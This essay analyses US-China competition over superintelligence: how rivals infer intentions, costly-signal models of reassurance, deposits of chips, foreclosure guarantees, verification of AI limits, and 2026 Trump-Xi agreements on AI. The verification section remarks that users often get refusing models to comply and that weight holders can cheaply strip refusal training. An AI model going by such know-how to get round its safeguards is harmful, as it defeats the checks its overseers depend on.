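States with different motives may all arm or expand under threat, so that behaviour reveals little about a state's motives. Its behaviour when it feels safe reveals more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials see a 40 per cent chance that China is greedy and a 60 per cent chance that it is insecure. China then expands its military AI while under heavy American pressure. If a greedy China would do this 90 per cent of the time and an insecure one 80 per cent of the time, the chance that China is greedy rises only to 43 per cent. Now suppose the pressure had eased first, and a greedy China would still have expanded 90 per cent of the time but an insecure one only 30 per cent of the time. The same expansion would raise the estimate to 67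 per cent, and if China held back instead, the estimate would fall to 9 per cent.

A government that keeps its rival under constant pressure therefore never gets the most useful evidence. But easing the pressure is risky if the rival turns out to be greedy, and a patient greedy state might hold back for a while to seem harmless. A mixed state is even harder to recognize, because each of its actions could have either motive.

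Officials sometimes judge a rival's intentions instead by whether its forces are larger than self-defence requires. This test can mislead them, because the two sides disagree about how much is enough. Under President Obama, the United States moved more forces to East Asia in response to China's growing military. According to Glaser, China thought the American forces already there were sufficient for their stated purpose, so it took the move as a sign of hostility.

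Taiwan shows how hard it can be to define greed. China regards the island as part of its homeland and considers unification a matter of security. The United States rejects the use of force to settle the question. Even purely defensive weapons on Taiwan threaten China's aims, because they make an invasion harder and might encourage the island to declare independence. Glaser concludes that the United States has only bad options there.

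Elsewhere, Glaser thinks the security dilemma between the two countries should be mild, because an ocean separates them and both have nuclear forces that could survive an attack. Superintelligence might remove the nuclear part of that protection. The more decisive an American expects superintelligence to be, the less reassuring Glaser's reasoning is.

### The dispute over Chinese aims

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) is the largest recent attempt to show that China's aims are limited. It analyses 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, focusing on three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". It concludes that China is a status quo power that worries mostly about regime stability and, outside its borders, cares mainly about sovereignty and trade.

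The introduction to the article, which the newsletter Pekingnology reprinted, also argues that almost every major issue that concerns Beijing today goes back at least to the nineteenth century, and that Xi created none of the country's core interests. If China's aims have stayed the same while its power has grown enormously, more power does not necessarily bring larger aims.

Kang and his co-authors argued against people who have made American policy. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's White House, has written that China wants to displace the United States as world leader. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official under Trump, thinks China could turn to the Philippines after taking Taiwan. *China's Strategic Vision* (2023), by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, describes a China that wants to avenge past humiliation and regain a dominant place in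 the world. According to the report, Beijing expects the state with the greatest overall national power to set the rules for everyone else.

Doshi and several other scholars replied to Kang and his co-authors in 2026. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones objected that their data show only "what China says it wants" (Gruffydd-Jones 2026, abstract of his letter in *Correspondence*). Kang's team had anticipated this objection, arguing that Beijing teaches these statements to schoolchildren, so it at least wants its own people to believe them. Gruffydd-Jones pointed out that a government may not believe them itself.

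In *Correspondence*, a collection of letters (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argued that counting references to "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it attacks American policy. The collection also includes the objection that China has taken more risks as it has grown stronger, and that Kang's team overlooked China's clashes with its neighbours. This is the most damaging criticism because it concerns behaviour, and a country may keep the same goals for a century but become dangerous only when it can achieve them by force.

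Pekingnology defends the use of official statements, arguing that Western analysts often dismiss China's peaceful statements as propaganda but treat its hostile ones as sincere. It adds that the government would be hurt politically if it later contradicted a message it had repeated to 1.4 billion people. One reader replied that rising powers have seldom announced that they wanted to dominate others. Imperial Japan, for example, spoke of shared prosperity and resistance to Western imperialism. China's official language might therefore be much the same whatever its leaders intended.

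Minran Liu, a lecturer at the University of Queensland, applies the same standard to people who think China wants to dominate. In *We want to know what China wants*, an article for the Australian website Pearls and Irritations, he asks what evidence would change their minds. If China's weapons, its anger at American deployments and its fear of containment all count as proof of ambition, nothing China does could count as evidence against that ambition.

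The critics show that the speeches cannot establish peaceful intentions, but the critics have not shown that China plans to dominate the world. None of the evidence in this dispute is about what China would do with superintelligence, and its leaders may not have decided.

The prediction doesn't depend on who is right, because either kind of government has reason to resist. If Kang and his co-authors are correct, Chinese leaders care above all about keeping their regime stable, which an American superintelligence could threaten. If Doshi is correct, they have the same regime to protect and also larger ambitions that it could frustrate. The dispute matters far more for policy, because reassurance could calm a rival with limited aims but might help an ambitious one.

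### What if China does not expect superintelligence?

The Congress in the thought experiment has already accepted that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. Chinese leaders may not believe either claim, and their government's published plans give little sign that they do. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can develop into superintelligence. A fair role reversal would give the imaginary Congress the same doubts. It might then treat the Chinese lead as a commercial problem and do nothing drastic. By the same reasoning, China might let the United States win.

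This objection succeeds against any version of the argument that treats Chinese countermeasures as certain, because those countermeasures depend on what Chinese leaders come to believe. But their beliefs can change as AI improves, and a late change could be especially dangerous. A government that becomes worried five weeks before a rival's breakthrough, rather than five years, may decide it is too late to negotiate or to invest more in its own programme, and see sabotage or war as its only options.

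American talk about the race could also produce the belief. Mateusz warns that the AGI programme that a US commission recommended in 2024 could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted that the commission's report cited no evidence for its claims about Chinese intentions.

Mateusz doubts that any AI would let the United States impose its will on China without unacceptable losses, given that far weaker opponents resisted the Americans in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Even if he is right, both countries could take enormous risks in pursuit of an advantage they wrongly believe AI would give them.

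### Could China's fear be a reason to hurry?

An American strategist could accept the whole prediction and draw the opposite conclusion to the forum essay's. If China is likely to attack once it sees superintelligence coming, the dangerous period lasts from that moment until the United States succeeds, and racing would shorten it. A large lead might also discourage China from competing. In his interview with Schneider, Amodei said it would be rational for both countries to keep pushing the technology forward if they were evenly matched. Anthropic wants democracies to have a commanding lead by 2028 partly to avoid such a "neck-and-neck race".

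Whether a faster American programme reduces the risk of a Chinese attack depends on how much it alarms China. Suppose a cautious programme would take 24 months and the chance of an attack would be 1 per cent each month. The total risk would be about 21 per cent. A programme that took half as long would reduce it to about 11 per cent if the monthly risk stayed the same. If the faster programme frightened China enough to raise the monthly risk to 3 per cent, the total would be about 31 per cent. With these invented figures, the faster programme reduces the total risk only if it less than doubles the monthly risk. The calculation leaves out any extra accidents that haste might cause.

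The United States might try to race secretly to avoid alarming China further. Delaney doubts this would work, because American AI projects are probably not secure enough to keep Chinese spies out.

The same reasoning can lead to an attack. Mateusz observes that even a state that expects to win the race might strike its rival to remove the remaining chance of losing. The forum essay encourages Americans to sympathize with a Congress that prefers nuclear war to Chinese superintelligence, which could unintentionally lead them to conclude that the United States should attack before China gets that far. Chinese planners can reason the same way, which would produce the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

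The thought experiment therefore does not settle whether to slow down, race or attack. It shows that each option has a downside, which supporters of that option have to estimate.

### What the argument does establish

The premises support the conclusion that Chinese leaders will probably feel threatened if they come to believe that the United States is close to a decisive lead and see no limits on how it would use that lead. American good intentions would not be enough to prevent this. Chinese leaders would probably respond in a way that harms American interests, though the argument cannot show whether they would choose espionage, a larger programme or an attack.

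Mateusz notes that people debating whether to race usually assume that decisive AI is possible, that the United States could build it soon enough, and that American dominance would be good. Even if all three assumptions are true, supporters of racing still need to show that it is the best choice once China has reacted. Supporters of restraint similarly need a plan that would work even if China is partly greedy.

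Reversing roles is also useful for smaller decisions. In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, Jackson, who worked in Obama's Pentagon, suggests that American officials ask how each new sanction, arms sale or military exercise makes their country safer and how it affects China's view of American intentions. When China does something unwelcome, they should ask how far it is responding to the United States. Officials can ask these questions without believing that China is harmless, since Jackson himself doubts that either country's intentions are purely defensive.

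Chinese officials can ask themselves the same questions. If they would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence kindly, they should not expect Americans to be satisfied with a Chinese one.

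## How can a state reassure a rival that fears its AI?

A government that knows a rival fears its AI may still have no easy way to reassure it. Its promises prove little, so theorists usually recommend costly signals. But the more a state could gain from superintelligence, the more it would sacrifice to look harmless while building it.

### What a signal has to cost

Suppose a benign state, which wants years of cooperation, gains 10 from the rival's trust, while an exploitative state gains only 6 because it can cheat just once before the rival stops trusting it. If a reassuring step means giving up 5, both kinds of state will take it, so the rival can't tell them apart. If it means giving up more than 6 but less than 10, only the benign state will take it.

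Now suppose AI would let the exploiter turn a single betrayal into permanent dominance, making the rival's trust worth 50 to it. The benign state still won't give up more than 10 to earn that trust, and the exploiter would give up that much too. The rival therefore can't tell the two apart by any sacrifice the benign state is willing to make.

In Kydd's model of reassurance, the signal is cooperation itself. Both kinds of state lose equally if the rival takes advantage of them, but only the exploiter gives up something it wants by cooperating, namely the chance to take advantage of the rival. Yoder and Haynes use a version with these payoffs:

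| | Benign state | Exploitative state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It competes, the rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both compete | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the rival competes | −1 | −1 |

The two states play twice. The payoffs in the first round are the same but multiplied by α, which sets how much is at stake. Let t be the probability that each state initially assigns to the other being benign. If t is below one half, cooperation in the first round is fully convincing when

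2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

The first round has to matter enough that an exploiter would not cooperate in it just to cheat later, when more is at stake, but not so much that even a benign state finds cooperation too risky. If t is 20 per cent, the first round has to be between 40 and 67 per cent as important as the second.

Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. This follows from the formula, but the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low. At 5 per cent trust, the first round has to be between 10 and 11 per cent as important as the second, and no government could judge the stakes that precisely.

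A large prize from AI can eliminate the range of convincing first steps. Suppose successful exploitation in the second round is worth E to an exploiter instead of 2, and nothing else changes. The lower limit rises from 2t to E × t, so at 20 per cent trust no first step is convincing once E is above about 3.3. This result depends on the prize growing only in the second round. Yoder and Haynes cite other models, including some of their own, in which states can still reassure each other while power is shifting.

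### Tests of reassurance

Offensive realist theorists such as Rosato doubt that states can find the right first step in practice. They argue that a step small enough for a frightened state to risk is also small enough for an exploiter to fake. Kydd's model shows that rational states can escape this problem, but leaders may not reason as the model assumes. Yoder and Haynes therefore reproduced the model's incentives in a laboratory, where participants could not talk to each other.

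Reassurance worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in his model. Even the most credible signals left participants quite unsure about each other, and many benign pairs kept competing. Benign players also cooperated considerably less when initial trust was low, although in the model they can overcome low trust by choosing smaller stakes. Governments may do worse than the participants because they have to guess what each kind of opponent stands to gain, which players in the game know.

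In a 1987 experiment, Plous compared two strategies for dealing with a suspicious opponent. Some participants faced a strategy that matched their choices, and others faced one that cooperated unconditionally before it began matching. Matching alone kept people competing in both the prisoner's dilemma and the perceptual dilemma. Opening with cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

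Matching a rival's moves probably fails because each state keeps responding to suspicion with more suspicion. Unconditional cuts can break this loop, but only if the rival prefers mutual disarmament to arming alone. Gorbachev was betting that the West had this preference when he made unilateral cuts.

The order of a state's concessions may also matter. In the working paper *Patterns of Cooperation and Public Opinion on Rapprochement*, Han and Chadefaux (2026) surveyed 2,324 American adults about a possible military de-escalation in the South China Sea in 2028. One group read nothing about Chinese cooperation, and another read only that China had cooperated. Each of the other four groups read about a different pattern of cooperation (steady, erratic, growing or shrinking), with the amount of cooperation held equal.

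News of Chinese cooperation made respondents more likely to expect further Chinese restraint and to support cuts in American naval deployments. Steady cooperation persuaded them more than erratic cooperation, and growing cooperation more than shrinking cooperation. Erratic and shrinking cooperation both had less effect than cooperation described without mention of a pattern.

This complicates the lesson of Plous's experiment. A state that opens with its largest concession has only smaller ones left to offer, and the rival's public may conclude that the state is losing interest. Opening with a step the state can repeat or exceed would be safer. However, Han and Chadefaux studied citizens' reactions to a hypothetical case, and neither experiment was about AI.

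### Why AI makes promises harder to believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the theory of costly signals to American AI. They ask how the United States could show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. The aim is to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

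Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to reassurance. The power-shift problem is a version of the commitment problem. A penalty that would deter a country now might seem trivial once AI has made the country much stronger and richer. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Voters replace presidents, and power may change the people who hold it. If each of the next three presidents had an 80 per cent chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all three would keep it would be about 51 per cent.

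They then consider four kinds of cost, which differ in when a state pays and whether the amount depends on its later behaviour.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The amount depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **The state pays now** | Sunk costs, such as the expense of mobilizing troops | Reducible costs, such as a deposit that it gets back if it keeps its promise |
| **The state pays later** | Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Tying hands, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

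Sunk and instalment costs are poor ways to show restraint. An aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive attack, because it expects to gain more from the power it is building. So it will accept the same costs, wait, and then do as it likes. The exploiter in the earlier example would accept a cost of up to 50.

Tying hands could work if a state would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain from dominance. Patell and Guest doubt that it would. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Foreign pressure might not hold the country to its promise either, as Delaney also warned. The country would still have some reason to keep its promise, because it might rather be admired for its prosperity than hated as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make the promise credible.

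Reducible costs are more promising because a benign state expects to get its money back. In the earlier example, suppose the state hands a deposit worth 60 to a third party. If it keeps its promise, it gets the deposit back and also benefits from the rival's trust. If it exploits the rival, it gains 50 but loses the 60. Even an exploiter would then do better by keeping the promise, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of state it faces.

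The practical problems are considerable. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until then. Patell and Guest suggest depositing computing power instead of money. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An American government with overwhelming power might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and its main target at the same time.

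The size of the deposit is also hard to set. A deposit worth 5 per cent of national income now would be worth only 0.5 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger. A much bigger deposit might solve this, but Congress would be unlikely to approve it.

### Giving up the ability to attack

A state could reassure a rival without proving its intentions by making an attack on the rival impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might ensure that its AI systems lack certain abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons, or that the systems refuse to use such abilities against other countries, whoever gives the order. A rival that was sure of this would not need to trust American leaders. Delaney's proposal to train AI never to help overthrow a foreign government is one example.

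Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. The guarantee would also have to cover the systems' inventions, since a discovery in physics or biology could become a weapon that works without AI. And it would have to cover the next generation of AI, which current systems help build. A system might refuse to help unless its successor had the same restriction, but that would make the restriction very hard to remove if it proved to be a mistake.

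The same idea could apply to weapons. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to aggression, and a mechanism that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if the United States struck first. Locks on nuclear weapons already prevent individuals from launching them without authorization, but no country has locked weapons against its own government in this way. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

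### What verification can show

A foreclosure guarantee reassures a rival only if the rival can check it. According to Patell and Guest, the rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others.

Inspectors could provide some evidence for the first claim by testing a declared system. But even if the system refuses a thousand dangerous requests, someone may still find a way to make it comply, as users have often done with other systems. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply remove its training to refuse. Inspectors would therefore need to know that the system in use is still the one they tested.

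The second claim is harder to check because inspectors would have to show that something does not exist. They could track advanced chips and look for secret data centres, but small gaps in their count would matter. If a country had five million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 97 per cent of them, the missing 150,000 would be enough for a dangerous project that needed 100,000.

Verification can show, with some margin of error, that a country is respecting a limit at the time of an inspection, but not what its leaders want or what they will do if they expel the inspectors. A good verification system could still give the rival time to respond before a breach became decisive, so the rival would not have to assume the worst at once.

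Inspections can also cause harm. A rival might learn from them how to build more capable AI, which gives the inspected country a reason to limit inspections. They could also reveal that two countries are closer in capability than either thought. In some models of an AI race, this leads both countries to cut back on safety.

### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest describe several measures, most of which would not need a technical breakthrough. They think each measure would probably be too weak alone, but several together might be enough.

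- **Diplomacy.** Officials and unofficial experts could meet regularly. Their statements would be cheap talk, but repeated meetings would help each side notice when the other's aims had changed, and they could prepare the ground for costlier commitments.
- **Rules for AI systems.** Respect for other countries' sovereignty could become part of model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. This would send a signal even if the government could get around it.
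- **Appointments and procedures.** A president could appoint people with a record of restraint to senior military posts. The government could also require audits whenever officials removed a restriction from an AI system.
- **Oversight by Congress.** New laws could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and could tell more members about secret weapons and covert operations.

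Depending on their wording, such laws might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. Stronger oversight would also depend on members of Congress objecting to an attack that might benefit their own country.

Some of these measures could alarm the rival. If the Pentagon announced new rules for AI-derived weapons, Chinese analysts might conclude that such weapons were close. Beijing may also want reassurance about American companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

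Patell and Guest wrote only about the United States, but China would face the same problems if it took the lead. Some might be harder for China to solve, because it has no independent legislature or courts that could hold its government to a promise.

### Why uncertainty helps

If a rival were certain that the United States would soon gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against them, probably none of the near-term measures would reassure them. Real rivals are less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that American leaders would want to use it against them, and these doubts make them easier to reassure.

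Suppose Chinese leaders would consider a preventive attack only if they saw more than a 20 per cent chance that the United States would destroy their state. They think there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if it is possible, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against them. The overall chance is 24 per cent. If American restraint lowered the last estimate from 80 to 60 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 18 per cent, below the threshold. If they were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it first, the last estimate would have to fall to 20 per cent for them not to consider an attack.

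A rival may also expect to catch up eventually. American commitments would then have to last only until it did, which makes the type-shift problem less serious.

This argument depends on rivals remaining uncertain. If progress in AI removed Chinese leaders' doubts, a commitment that once reassured them might no longer be enough.

### What governments have promised

The United States and China have made several joint statements about AI, but none limits how capable either country's AI may become. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government offered the other a way to check that they do.

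In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it reports no major breakthroughs.

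A recent near miss may have given the two governments a reason to want the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN story about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot in the spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the finding. The commentary notes that negotiators met two days after CNN published the story, but neither government has publicly connected the two events.

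An incident channel could help in such a case, because one side could ask the other about a suspicious report before acting on it. It would do less to ease the fear that the other side will deliberately use superior AI to dominate. The channel's basic details were also unsettled. According to Huxiu, the two governments had not agreed by late September on who would decide what counts as a serious threat to national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that they had still not explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

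US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that the dialogue would also cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest first step towards verification, because two governments that test AI differently would struggle to agree on whether a system is dangerous.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as a ban on launching any "major military operation" without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing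 a single target, but the second might not.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the promise of human involvement will work in practice.

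A state can promise its rival that a human will approve any missile launch. This is easy to promise, because neither leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a war without him. The promise is hard to verify, however, since an outsider who sees a launch cannot tell whether a person approved it. If both countries keep the promise, it should reduce the danger of an accidental war. But a state with superintelligence could still dominate its rival without breaking it, as long as a human gave the orders.

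Washington could make the promise harder to break by writing it into the military's rules of engagement or, as Patell and Guest suggest, by adding a public policy against first strikes with AI-derived weapons. So far, it has combined the promise with tighter limits on Chinese AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the competition was unrelated to the military agreement and that American companies' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese AI.

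Earlier in the year, the United States allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Chinese officials may see a year of looser and then tighter controls as the kind of erratic cooperation that was less persuasive to the Americans in Han and Chadefaux's survey. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
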